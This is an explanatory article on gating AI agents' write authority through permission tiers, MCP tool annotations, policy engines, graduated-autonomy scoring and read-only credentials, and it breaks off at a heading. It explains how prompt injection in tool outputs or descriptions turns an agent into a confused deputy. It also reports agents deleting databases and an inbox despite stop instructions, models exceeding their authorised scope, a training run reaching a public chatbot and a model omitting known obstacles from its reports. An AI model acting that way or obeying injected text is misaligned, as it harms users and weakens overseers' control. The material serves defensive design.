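# Gating an AI agent's write authority: permission tiers, policy engines and approvals in high-risk work

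## Why an agent's right to change things is separated from its right to read

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools, which are software functions that let it look things up or change them. It can use some tools to search a company's files, read its server logs and compare prices, and others to edit those files, restart the servers or pay an invoice. An organisation that uses agents for risky work can let them read and analyse freely but require every action that would change something outside the agent to pass a check first. The right to make such changes is the agent's write authority, and the check is a gate. A gate may consist of written rules, a person who must approve the action, a second model that reviews the proposal, or a mixture.

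File systems and databases have separated permission to read from permission to write for decades. An agent complicates this because it chooses its actions based on text it has just read, some of which strangers may have written.

### The path of one tool call

Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy a shared Google Drive folder, and the agent decides to delete an old spreadsheet. The language model can only produce text, so it writes a tool call, which is a short structured request containing the name of a tool (such as "delete file") and its arguments (here, the spreadsheet's identifier). Software outside the model then carries out the request or refuses it.

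Much of that software now follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) describes its parts. The host is the application the user interacts with, such as Claude Desktop. A server is a program that wraps an outside service, in this case Drive, and offers its functions as tools. Inside the host, a client handles the connection to each server. When it connects, the client receives the names, descriptions and parameters of the server's tools. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments. The client then sends the call as a message to the server, which runs it.

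The server still has to call Drive, and Drive accepts the call only with a credential, meaning a password, key or token that establishes whose authority the call carries and how far that authority extends. Here the credential is a token that the folder's owner granted earlier, probably by clicking on a consent screen. Drive checks the token and deletes the spreadsheet. It has no access to the conversation, so it cannot distinguish a deletion the owner wanted from one the model requested by mistake. If the token had covered only reading, Drive would have refused the request. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives a similar example, in which ChatGPT can reach a user's Drive only if the user enables a Drive tool, a browser tool together with the login, or a code tool together with access tokens.

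A gate belongs between the model's proposed call and the credential used to run it, and MCP does not supply one. Microsoft noted in an April 2026 developer post that the protocol has no built-in point at which software checks a call against a policy before running it. Host developers decide what to put there. Source code shows that NextChat passes the model's request straight to the server and writes a log entry, while ChatMCP opens a dialog box that stays on the screen until the user allows or cancels the call. Across 1,723 MCP applications on GitHub, Majeed and colleagues found that 90.8% logged at least some tool activity and 77.2% had switches for turning servers or tools on and off, but only 37.2% required approval before a tool ran. These figures describe only the hosts. A missing approval step matters much less if the host's token allows only reading, as it may.

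### Where unwanted writes come from

An agent can propose a change that nobody in charge of it wanted, either because an outsider planted the idea or because the model made a mistake.

Prompt injection works because a model receives the developer's rules, the user's request, web pages and tool outputs as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data. An attacker can therefore plant text in the data that the model treats as an instruction. Microsoft describes two ways this can happen. The text can be in a tool's response, so that the output of one call steers the next, or a malicious server can hide it in a tool's description, which the model reads before it calls any tool.

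An injection can cause a write only if the agent encounters the text and has a tool that can act on it. Stein notes that open web access makes the encounter more likely, and that the action then requires something like a tool for sending email or cryptocurrency. Criminals have already manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information or transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. An agent whose job is to read will keep encountering hostile text, but its operator has more control over which tools it has and what checks it must pass before using them.

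An agent can do harm by mistake, without any attacker. Stein cites agents in production that deleted live databases and exposed the records of hundreds of thousands of patients. The deletion at the software company PocketOS, discussed in "How gates fail", is another example. In Stein's account, the underlying model determines how prone an agent is to go wrong, while the tools determine whether the fault turns into a harmful action. An agent that can only analyse may still mislead its user, but the error has no effect until a person acts on it. A gate can also block the deletion of a live database without establishing whether an attacker or a misunderstanding led the agent to propose it.

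### Why an instruction is not a permission

The easiest safeguard to add is a line in the prompt telling the agent never to delete anything without asking. The model receives that line as more text, which may well make a deletion less likely, but if the model makes the delete call anyway, the access token still authorizes it.

*CodeCompass* (2026), a study of coding agents, shows how unreliably an agent can follow an instruction in its system prompt. The researchers told an agent to call a tool for looking up a program's structure before it edited any file. In 51 of 88 trials (58%), the agent never called it. Compliance varied by task. The agent followed the instruction in 6 of 27 trials on one kind of task, none of 30 on another, and all 31 on tasks with hidden dependencies, where the researchers had put the instruction in a checklist at the end of the prompt. They suspect that the model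 skipped the tool when ordinary searching was mostly sufficient. A model might take a prohibition on deleting things more seriously than this procedural instruction, but an operator can hardly rely on an instruction that the agent always follows for one kind of task and never for another.

Microsoft tested an agent with safety rules that were closer to prohibitions and existed only in the prompt. Across 60 prompts, 45 adversarial and 15 legitimate, it reports a policy violation rate of 26.67%. Its post describes this as more than one in four adversarial scenarios, which would be 12 of 45, although 16 of all 60 prompts gives the same percentage. The exact rate deserves little weight because the test was small and in-house, and the post introduces Microsoft's own policy-checking toolkit.

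Developers also train models to stay within their assigned task, but how well this works varies by model and by test. After its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 0%. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation.

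The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was a step back by OpenAI's own standard, and in late September 2026 the company shelved its planned October release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to work beyond its authorised scope without checking back, and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in its place on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The safety document for that release, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the new model about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely to omit known obstacles when it reports on its work. This is a problem for any reviewer who relies on the agent's own account of a proposed change.

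In a separate incident on 20 September, a different OpenAI model in a training run that should have stayed offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then paused training of its most capable models, and Bloomberg reports that it resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

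### Older principles for the same problem

Computer security researchers worked out most of the relevant ideas long before language models existed. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and gates for agents use three of them.

Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires, so an agent that only diagnoses faults should hold a read-only token. Complete mediation means that the system must check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of schemes that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in the meantime, and the same suspicion applies to a button marked "always allow". Fail-safe defaults, now called default deny, means that the system refuses access unless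 a rule explicitly permits it. They favored this because a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, possibly without anybody noticing.

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a failure that these principles do not fully cover. A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. A user who had no right to access those records named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system checked the write and allowed it because the compiler had permission. The fault was that the compiler used its own authority to carry out someone else's request. Hardy's remedy was for the caller to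 pass along the right to a file together with its name.

An agent under prompt injection is a confused deputy. Whoever wrote a web page has no right to the user's mailbox, but the agent does, and if it follows instructions on the page, it lets a stranger use that access. This is worse than the original confused deputy example, in which a compiler misused its authority on a file name that came from a known caller.

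In a networking document published by the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2000 (RFC 2753), Raj Yavatkar, Dimitrios Pendarakis and Roch Guerin separated the policy decision point, which decides whether a request is acceptable, from the policy enforcement point, which acts on that decision. For agents, a policy engine such as Open Policy Agent makes the decision, and the component that stops or forwards the tool call enforces it. One set of rules can then serve many agents, and an auditor can read the rules without reading the agents' code. But the separation gives no protection if the agent can get the credential another way. If the agent can open a file containing a token, it can use the token without going through the enforcement point, so mediation is no longer complete.

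### Where the line cuts the work

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, divides a job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. On the paper's ten-level scale of automation, a computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if a person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person.

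An agent that looks after servers might collect logs, work out that one machine is running short of memory, decide to restart it, and then do so. The line between reading and writing falls just before the restart, so the agent can freely do everything up to finishing a proposal, including choosing what to do.

A human reviewer comes in after the agent has gathered the evidence, interpreted it and narrowed the options to one, and can approve the result without having thought about the alternatives. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens listed complacency among the drawbacks that a designer should weigh. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, place a boundary earlier, at inference. They divide an agent's authority into data access, inference rights, tool rights and action rights, and argue that traditional access control governs only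 data access, so what an agent may infer needs its own control. Their argument has some merit where an inference can do harm by itself, as when a doctor believes a wrong diagnosis. Placing the boundary later, at the point of action, still has a practical advantage, because software can intercept a tool call but cannot reliably observe how a model reaches a decision.

### How much of agents' tool use is writing

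Stein's study, from the UK AI Security Institute, attempts to measure this across the public MCP ecosystem, covering 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted them into perception tools (which read data), reasoning tools (which analyse it) and action tools (which change something outside the agent). Fourteen human validators each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's label 81% of the time.

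Stein estimated usage from monthly downloads on the main JavaScript and Python package registries, which covered 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. By that measure, the share of action tools rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among published tools, 50.6% read and 36.0% act, so developers evidently write more tools for reading but install more that change things. Most action tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions are growing fast.

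The 65% is based on downloads, which don't show how much a server is used. Each download installs a whole server, often with reading and writing tools together, and may lead to thousands of calls or to none. The count also leaves out servers that run remotely. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. The action class is also broader than write authority, since it includes logging in and running code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the code may change nothing that matters.

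Stein attributes the rise to general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. With these, reading and writing are no longer split between separate tools. The same mouse click can open a report or submit a payment, depending on what is under the pointer, so a gate that checks only the tool's name has to block both or neither.

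## Sorting actions into tiers and moving an agent between them

Sorting actions into permission tiers, each with a single rule, settles which calls a gate checks and how strictly. Four tiers are enough for most purposes: the agent runs an action freely, runs it and notifies someone, asks first, or never runs it. Sending every call to a person is the simplest policy, but it makes routine work wait behind the serious cases. AWS's design advice page *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lists uniform review as a common mistake for this reason.

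### What decides an action's tier

The obvious first way to sort an agent's actions is by whether they change anything. An agent that handles refunds for an online shop can look up the wrong order and then the right one without changing the shop's records, but if it refunds the wrong order, somebody has to get the money back.

An action's reversibility is a separate property, and it depends on whether the shop's staff can undo the effect in practice. They can cancel store credit until the customer spends it. They can't recall an email that the customer has already read, and they may need the customer's help to recover a card refund.

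An action that reaches outside the company is harder to contain, because the company doesn't control what happens next. Even a lookup on another firm's website sends information out and brings untrusted text in. A tool's tier should also reflect the most that a single call can do, even if the agent normally uses it for small things. One tool might refund a single $20 order, while another with a similar name refunds everyone who bought a recalled toaster.

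When sorting actions into tiers, it is easiest to overlook whether an action alters the agent's own permissions. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which coding agents build and run scientific computations on shared research computers. An agent can edit files in a user's project without asking, but it must always ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, which holds the agent's configuration and the file of commands that run when the user opens a terminal. An unnoticed edit to either could change what the agent may do. The developers added the approval requirement after working with the deployed system.

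Suppose the shop sets these tiers. A call that changes nothing and stays inside the company runs freely. A change that staff can undo triggers a notification, and so does contact with one fixed outside party. The agent must ask first if staff cannot undo the change, if the call moves more than $50, or if the agent can choose whom to contact outside the company. It may never run a call that affects many customers at once or alters its own permissions. If a call's properties fall into different tiers, the strictest tier applies.

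| Tool | Changes anything? | Can staff undo it? | Reaches outside? | Most that one call can affect | Alters own permissions? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | No | Nothing to undo | No | One order | No | Run freely |
| Search the refund policy | No | Nothing to undo | No | One search | No | Run freely |
| Track a parcel with the courier | No | Nothing to undo | Courier only | One parcel | No | Run and notify |
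| Add a note to a case | Yes | Yes | No | One case | No | Run and notify |
| Issue store credit up to $50 | Yes | Yes, until spent | No | $50 | No | Run and notify |
| Email a standard refund confirmation | Yes | No | The customer | One message | No | Ask first |
| Refund a card payment | Yes | Not reliably | The customer's bank | Price of one order | No | Ask first |
| Delete a customer's account | Yes | No | No | One customer's records | No | Ask first |
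| Refund every buyer of a product | Yes | Not reliably | Many banks | Thousands of payments | No | Never |
| Raise the agent's refund limit | Yes | Yes | No | Every later refund | Yes | Never |

Raising the refund limit looks low-risk in several columns, because staff can reset the limit in a minute and nothing leaves the company. A method that averaged the columns might therefore let the agent raise it and send a notification, and every later refund would then pass a weaker check. Letting the strictest property decide the tier prevents this, but it is sometimes too strict. It puts the standard confirmation email in the same tier as deleting an account, because staff can reverse neither. A busy shop would probably make an exception for that email. A written exception for one tool, with fixed wording and a fixed recipient, is safer than a looser rule for everything.

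A table like this covers one call at a time, so it misses harm that builds up over many calls. A hundred $50 store credits add up to $5,000, but each one is in the "run and notify" tier. The shop needs a daily limit on the total as well as a limit per call.

It also misses harm that comes from a combination of tools. A March post from Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind the MCP standard, gives the example of a tool for searching emails, whose risk depends on what other tools the agent has. The post draws on the "lethal trifecta" described by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's message, follow the instructions in it and send the private data out. The refund agent has all three because it can see order records,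 reads customers' complaints and sends email. The shop could respond with a tier that depends on what has already happened in the session. For instance, any message containing customer data would start to need approval once the agent had read text from outside.

### The same actions under three schemes

AWS sorts actions into three tiers by their impact and reversibility. Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, and the agent runs them unattended. Notify actions carry medium risk, and the agent runs them but keeps an operator informed. Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible and need a person's explicit consent. Either property alone is enough to require approval, as in the refund table. AWS advises companies to write these tiers as rules in Cedar, a policy language covered in "How a policy engine decides on a proposed write", so that software applies them when the agent makes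 a call.

PegasusAI Studio, the system that Thareja and colleagues built, also has three levels, but they set how independently the agent acts. At "assist", the agent answers questions and proposes changes, and the user makes them. At "approve", the default, the agent makes changes itself but needs confirmation for writes outside the user's project and data directories, and for every computation it submits to the shared machines, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. Reading logs and documentation needs no approval.

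*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source framework for personal assistants that sorts tools by where they come from. Internal tools, which ship with the framework, run without approval because, Zhu, Wang and colleagues argue, they cannot affect anything outside the agent's own scope. External tools, which include any MCP server the user installed, file operations and calls to outside services, need the user's consent for every call.

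PegasusAI Studio and SemaClaw were not designed for refunds, but their rules carry over to the shop's agent easily enough.

| Action | AWS | PegasusAI Studio at "approve" | SemaClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order through an installed tool | Runs | Runs | Asks |
| Add a note to a case | Runs | Runs if the case file is in the project directory, otherwise asks | Asks |
| Email the customer | Asks | Asks | Runs through the built-in messaging tool, asks through an installed one |
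| Refund a card payment | Asks | Asks | Asks |

All three stop the card refund. They differ on the lower-risk actions, SemaClaw most of all. It requires approval for a harmless lookup because somebody else wrote the tool. It may not require approval for an email, because Zhu and colleagues list outbound message delivery among the built-in tools that are exempt. That is hard to reconcile with their argument that internal tools cannot affect anything outside the agent. The risk depends on whom the tool can message. A tool that only posts to the user's own chat is fairly harmless, while one that can write to customers lets the agent do something irreversible before anybody has seen it. A tool's origin is a reasonable guide to whether its code is trustworthy, but it doesn't reliably show what a particular call will do.

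### Who supplies the label

Somebody has to classify "look up an order" as a read and "refund a card payment" as an irreversible write. The shop's own staff can do this for tools they know, but an application that connects to a stranger's MCP server depends on the server's developer to describe its tools. The MCP standard has included tool annotations for this purpose since March 2025. Besides a display name, the annotations consist of four true-or-false fields.

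| Annotation | What it means if true | Value if the author leaves it out | What a host can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation if true |
| destructiveHint | The tool may destroy something rather than only add to it | True | Warn the user if true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure if true |
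| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties | True | Check the output for untrusted text if true |

The default values are deliberately pessimistic. If a tool's author writes no annotations, the host should assume that the tool changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside systems. An unlabelled tool that only reads the weather therefore counts as destructive.

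Whoever runs a server can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files, so the specification requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This problem troubled the designers from the start. Model Context Protocol's post quotes Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the standard's creators, who wondered how a client would use a flag it knew it couldn't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers altogether. The designers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. Model Context Protocol's C# reference page, *Class ToolAnnotations*, is close to Hosmer's view and says that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

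Ignoring every label from an untrusted source seems stricter than necessary. A host can reasonably act on a "destructive" label from anyone, because a false one only adds an unnecessary click. It can still refuse to relax a check based on an untrusted "read-only" label, since a false one can cause users to lose files.

Even honest annotations leave gaps. Of the five properties in the refund table, they cover whether a tool changes anything and whether it reaches outside, but they only partly cover reversibility and omit the amount at stake and the agent's own permissions. The "destructive" label separates changes that remove or overwrite something from changes that only add, and the March post advises marking additive operations as non-destructive. But some additions are hard to reverse, such as a refund, which adds a payment, or an email, which adds a message to somebody's inbox. A developer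 could follow the advice in good faith and label a refund tool non-destructive, and a host that asks for confirmation only before destructive calls would then issue refunds without asking. The idempotency label also matters for this tool, because if a refund call times out and the host tries again, the customer may be paid twice.

Many MCP servers supply no labels, or annotations, for their tools. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from the 7,258 in the official MCP registry that a user can install from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, and run locally. Afsar started each server once, without repairing it or supplying any login, and requested its list of tools. Only 195 servers responded properly. Of the 2,766 tools they offered, 1,626 (58.8%) had no annotations. Among the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 annotated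 every tool and 122 annotated none. The same software had found that 41.5% of tools lacked annotations in a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, so studies of well-known servers probably underestimate how often annotations are missing.

The 58.8% figure covers only servers that run locally and start without a login. Another 53 of the 400 servers needed credentials, and those may well be the ones that can access a user's account. One server offered 300 tools, so a few large servers can shift the percentage. Afsar counted whether annotations were present, and those annotations may still be wrong.

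A host that applied the pessimistic defaults to such a sample would ask for confirmation before using well over half the tools, including many that only read. This would annoy users and tempt developers to relax the defaults. Some hosts ignore the annotations altogether, as "How gates fail" discusses. For high-risk work, the operator's own staff should label the tools, treating the author's annotations as a first draft. Authors annotate either all of a server's tools or none, so staff can easily see which servers need labelling from scratch. A language model could help with the drafting, but human checkers agreed only 81% of the time with the model that sorted tools for Stein's study. That rate is too low for a gate, though adequate for the study's statistics. The March post also suggests feeding annotations into a policy engine that compares them with other evidence, so that no decision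 depends on the label alone.

### Tools that both read and write

A single label doesn't fit a tool that can take both harmless and destructive actions. A shell, which runs typed commands on a computer, can list the files in a folder or delete them. A database tool can look up one customer's address or delete every customer's record. Because an annotation describes the whole tool, an honest author has to mark both tools as destructive, and the host will then ask for approval before every harmless query. The group that maintains MCP's annotations plans to discuss whether some of them should be determined at the time of each call, which would help with tools like these.

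Until then, the host has to look at the arguments. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe software that sits between a model and its tools and does this. They write the decision as a function:

D(tool, arguments, state, policy) → allow, prompt or deny

Each rule in the policy tests the tool's name, the arguments and the state, which is the current condition of the session, such as the mode the user has chosen. If all the tests succeed, the rule's outcome applies. The outcome "prompt" means asking a person. The shop could write one rule that allows a database query if it only selects rows, another that prompts if the query updates a single order, and a third that denies any query that deletes a table.

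The software runs its checks in a fixed order, and the first rule that matches decides the outcome. It first refuses anything on a list of always-unsafe actions. If the user has chosen read-only mode, it then refuses every tool that lacks a read-only flag. Next it applies any prohibitions set for the run, then the host's rules, then the chosen mode's rules.

In read-only mode, a tool's read-only flag is checked before the host's rules are applied to its arguments. A shell, which can both read and write, is therefore refused if it lacks the flag, and the rules cannot make an exception even for listing a folder. This is safe, but it also blocks harmless commands, so the operator has a reason to offer separate tools for listing and searching files.

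The end of the list is more troubling, because if no rule matches, the software allows the call unless the tool carries a flag that demands confirmation. Jin and colleagues say that the software refuses unknown tools and malformed calls, but whether it prompts for a known tool that no rule covers again depends on somebody having labelled the tool correctly. An operator who wants default deny can add a final rule that prompts or refuses whenever nothing else has matched.

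It can be hard to tell from a call's arguments whether it will change data. A database query that begins like a search can call a stored function that changes data, and one shell command can start a script that contains many others, so a check that only looks for dangerous words will miss some of these. It is better for the shop to avoid guessing by giving the agent one database tool whose account has no right to write, and a few separate tools for specific changes, such as "correct the address on order X", each with its own tier. Where it has to keep a general-purpose tool, any call that the check cannot confidently recognise as a read should count as a write.

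The host may be unable to sort a web browser tool's actions by their arguments, because a click specifies only a position on the screen. Unless the host can find out what is under the pointer, the operator should keep the browser away from logged-in accounts or require approval for any action that might submit a form.

### Letting an agent earn a higher tier

The tiers described so far stay fixed until someone changes them. An operator who has watched an agent handle refunds well for months will want to check it less often, and may want a rule for when to do so. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* proposes one in which software scores the agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions and uses the score to set what the agent may do.

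The score is a weighted average of five measures. Accuracy (25%) measures whether tasks came out as expected. Safety (20%) measures whether the agent stays within set boundaries and uses only permitted tools. Consistency (20%) measures whether it uses its tools in its usual pattern. Compliance (20%) covers the quality of its reasoning before it acts and whether it keeps to its guardrails. Efficiency (15%) falls when the agent retries needlessly or wastes resources.

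| Tier | Score range | Score needed to move up into it | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0 to 40 | Every agent starts here | Read and list only |
| T2, supervised | 41 to 70 | 46 | Write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71 to 90 | 76 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| T4, autonomous | 91 to 100 | 96 | Everything, with an audit afterwards |

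To be promoted, an agent must keep its score at least five points above the bottom of the next range for a whole window. The five-point gap stops an agent with a score of about 71 from moving back and forth between T2 and T3. An agent is demoted immediately if its safety score drops below a set minimum or the software detects a prompt injection. It also moves down if its overall score falls to the bottom of its range. It makes sense for promotion to be slower than demotion, because a wrongly trusted agent can delete an account, while holding an agent back unnecessarily only adds some reviewing time.

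The component that enforces the tier sits outside the agent and looks up the current tier at every call. On probation, the agent sees only two tools. If one agent hands a task to another, the lower of their tiers applies, so an agent on probation cannot get a refund paid by passing the job to a trusted agent.

These tiers apply to the agent, while the autonomous, notify and approve tiers in AWS's other guidance apply to the action, so the two can conflict. An agent at T4 has full access, and people review its actions only afterwards. Under the action tiers, a person must approve any irreversible action, however good the agent's record is. An operator who uses both should apply the stricter one to each call. A good score would then let the agent issue store credits, which it cannot do on probation, but someone would still be notified of each credit, and a person would still have to approve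 any account deletion.

Averaging can also hide a low safety score. Suppose the refund agent scores 60 for safety and 95 for everything else. Safety contributes 0.20 × 60 = 12 points and the other four dimensions contribute 0.80 × 95 = 76, for a total of 88, which is in the "trusted" range. In AWS's design, the share of proposed actions that operators reject caps the safety score, so a 30% rejection rate limits it to 70. By the same rule, an agent can score as high as 60 for safety when operators reject 40% of its proposed actions, and it would be strange to call such an agent trusted.

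Even with a safety score of zero, the agent would total 76 if it scored 95 in everything else, and it would stay in T3. To prevent this, AWS's engineers gave safety a separate minimum, so that an agent below it moves down whatever its average. They don't give a value for the minimum, which matters because the agent in the example would stay trusted with a minimum of 50 but not with one of 80. It would be sensible to raise the minimum with each tier. Compliance, which includes keeping to guardrails, has the same weight as safety but no minimum, so an agent with a poor compliance score can still keep its tier if its average is high enough.

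### How much fifty clean actions prove

AWS offers its weights and boundaries as a starting template and publishes no results from an agent that ran under them. Simple statistics show how much an operator can learn from a window of 50 actions in the best case, where none of them went wrong.

Suppose an agent fails at random in a fraction p of its actions, each independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n actions without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

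p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 50, this gives 5.8%, so after 50 clean actions the operator can be 95% confident that the agent fails at most about once in 17 actions. Afsar used the same calculation in the registry study, where none of the 194 servers had annotations on only some of their tools. The 95% upper bound on the share of such servers was 1.53%.

The 5.8% is an upper limit, and the agent's failure rate may be much lower. But if the shop makes 200 refunds a day, nearly 12 would be bad at that rate, and the record doesn't rule that out. To show that its failure rate is below 0.1%, the agent would need about 2,995 clean actions in a row, since ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) is a little over 2,994. If it makes one mistake, it would need roughly 4,740 actions in total.

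On a more generous reading of AWS's promotion rule, each score looks back over 50 actions and has to stay high for another whole window, so the evidence covers about 99 actions. If none of those actions failed, the limit falls to 3.0%. But the rule only requires a high score, which can include some failures.

A rolling window also gives a mediocre agent many chances to pass. The 5.8% applies to 50 actions that the operator picked in advance. An agent that fails one time in 20 has only a 7.7% chance of getting through a particular set of 50 without a mistake, but if it keeps working, it will produce a clean run of 50 after about 240 actions on average. An agent that fails one time in 50 will do so after about 87. If promotion depended on a clean window, both would be promoted fairly soon. Immediate demotion would come only after a failure at the higher tier, where the agent can do more damage.

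An agent's actions also aren't really independent. The same model and prompt produce all of them, so an agent that misreads one kind of order will probably misread the next one like it. AWS's engineers point out that an agent can be accurate one day and wrong the next because somebody changed the prompt or the model. They require each change to the prompt, configuration or tools to pass a set of tests before release, and a single unauthorised tool call in an adversarial test blocks the release. Even when a new version passes, the older version's record is weaker evidence of how the new one will behave. Handling 50 polite customers well is also little evidence of how the agent will handle a complaint that contains a prompt injection.

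The largest gap is at the first promotion. An agent on probation can only read and list, so the 50 actions that earn it the right to write include no writes. The skills overlap, since an agent that finds the wrong order will refund the wrong order. But a refund also requires the agent to choose an amount, notice whether a colleague has already paid it, and stop if the request looks suspicious, none of which a lookup tests. Errors in lookups may also go unnoticed, making the agent's record look better than it is. AWS reduces the problem by keeping human approval for high-risk actions at T2, but an agent could still start making lower-risk writes, such as issuing a small store credit, based on its lookups alone.

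An agent can build up relevant evidence without any write authority if it drafts each refund and a person decides whether to pay it. Each draft then counts as one trial of that action. At 60 refunds a day, the 2,995 clean trials would take about 50 days. For an action that comes up twice a week, such as deleting an account, they would take almost 29 years. In practice, rare and irreversible actions will never accumulate enough trials to leave the "ask first" tier, so an operator may as well keep them there.

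This approach promotes a class of action and leaves the agent's other permissions alone, much as Utah's prescription pilot does with classes of medicine. Thareja and colleagues intend to do the same but have not moved any class of action to autopilot. Before moving one, such as resubmitting a computation after a repair, they would want evidence that the agent can do it reliably without human correction. For every failed computation, PegasusAI Studio now records whether the user asked the agent for help, whether they reran the computation, and how the new run ended. It then prompts the user to report whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. Thareja and colleagues had not yet collected any answers when they wrote their paper.

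## Holding an agent to reading and analysis

An agent on probation in AWS's scheme can only read and list, but how firmly such a restriction holds depends on where the operator sets it. "Read-only" can mean an instruction in the agent's prompt, a mode of the application that runs the agent, or a limit on the credential or operating system. All three look the same to an operator while the model behaves well, because the agent changes nothing.

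### What each kind of limit does when the model errs

Suppose an engineer at an online shop asks an agent why orders are failing at checkout. The agent misreads the logs, decides that a table of stuck orders is the cause, and tries to empty it.

If the only limit is a line in the prompt, the shop loses the table, because the agent's account still has the right to delete. In February 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta who had given it control of her computer, even though she had told it to confirm with her before acting. NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* reports that she lost her entire inbox, while Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that the agent nearly wiped it out and ignored her instructions to stop.

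If the read-only limit is a mode of the host application, the host blocks only the calls it recognises as writes. If a wrong label or a misleading script name gets a write past the host, it runs with all the account's rights. Some read-only modes built into tools can also be exited. The limit therefore belongs in the credential, because neither a model that makes an error nor a faulty host can use rights the account doesn't have.

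If the agent has a read-only credential, the database returns an error and the table remains intact. The agent can still read everything the account can read, and it can still give the engineer its wrong diagnosis.

### Putting the limit outside the model

For the shop's database, the administrator creates a separate account for the agent, which database software calls a role, and grants it the right to read the tables it needs. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, one command does this:

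`GRANT SELECT ON orders, payments TO order_reader;`

A new PostgreSQL role starts with no rights over existing tables, so the administrator doesn't have to list everything the agent may not do. But by default every role can run stored functions, and a function's author can make it run with the author's rights instead of the caller's. A read-only role could therefore change data by calling such a function, which is an example of Hardy's confused deputy. The administrator should revoke the right to run any such function that the agent doesn't need.

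The agent can also work on a replica, a copy of the database that the main server keeps up to date. The usual kind of PostgreSQL replica refuses all changes to the data, even from a function that runs with its author's rights, and a slow query there doesn't hold up customers at the checkout. But the copy runs slightly behind the original, so the agent may diagnose a fault that somebody has just fixed. This kind of replica also copies the accounts, so the agent's password may work on the main server too. The shop therefore still needs the read-only role, and preferably a firewall rule that blocks the agent from connecting to the main server.

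Outside services usually accept tokens, which the shop can restrict in scope and time. When the agent starts work, a small credential service could issue it a token that lets it read the checkout's error logs for 30 minutes and do nothing else. If the token ends up in a log file, whoever finds it the next day can't use it. The token still needs a narrow scope, because 30 minutes is enough time to delete a database. The credential service must also set the scope itself, because if it grants whatever the agent asks for, the agent can give itself write authority.

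An agent that runs commands on a computer needs a sandbox as well, and the operating system has to enforce it. A command can start other programs, and a check on the agent's own file-editing tool would miss whatever those programs do. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a page about its coding agent Codex, explains that programs such as package managers and test runners inherit the limits of the command that started them. Switching off network access complements the limits on files, because a command that cannot write to the local disk could still delete a cloud server if it had a connection and a suitable credential.

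The shop can go further and split the work between two processes. The first reads logs and customer messages, holds only read credentials and produces a proposal. The second holds the write credential and accepts only proposals in a fixed form, such as an order number and a new status, which it puts through the gate. Text that an attacker planted in a customer's message can still distort the proposal, but the second process never receives that text. The two processes need separate user accounts, since otherwise the first could read the second's token from the disk.

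### Codex: what is possible and when it must ask

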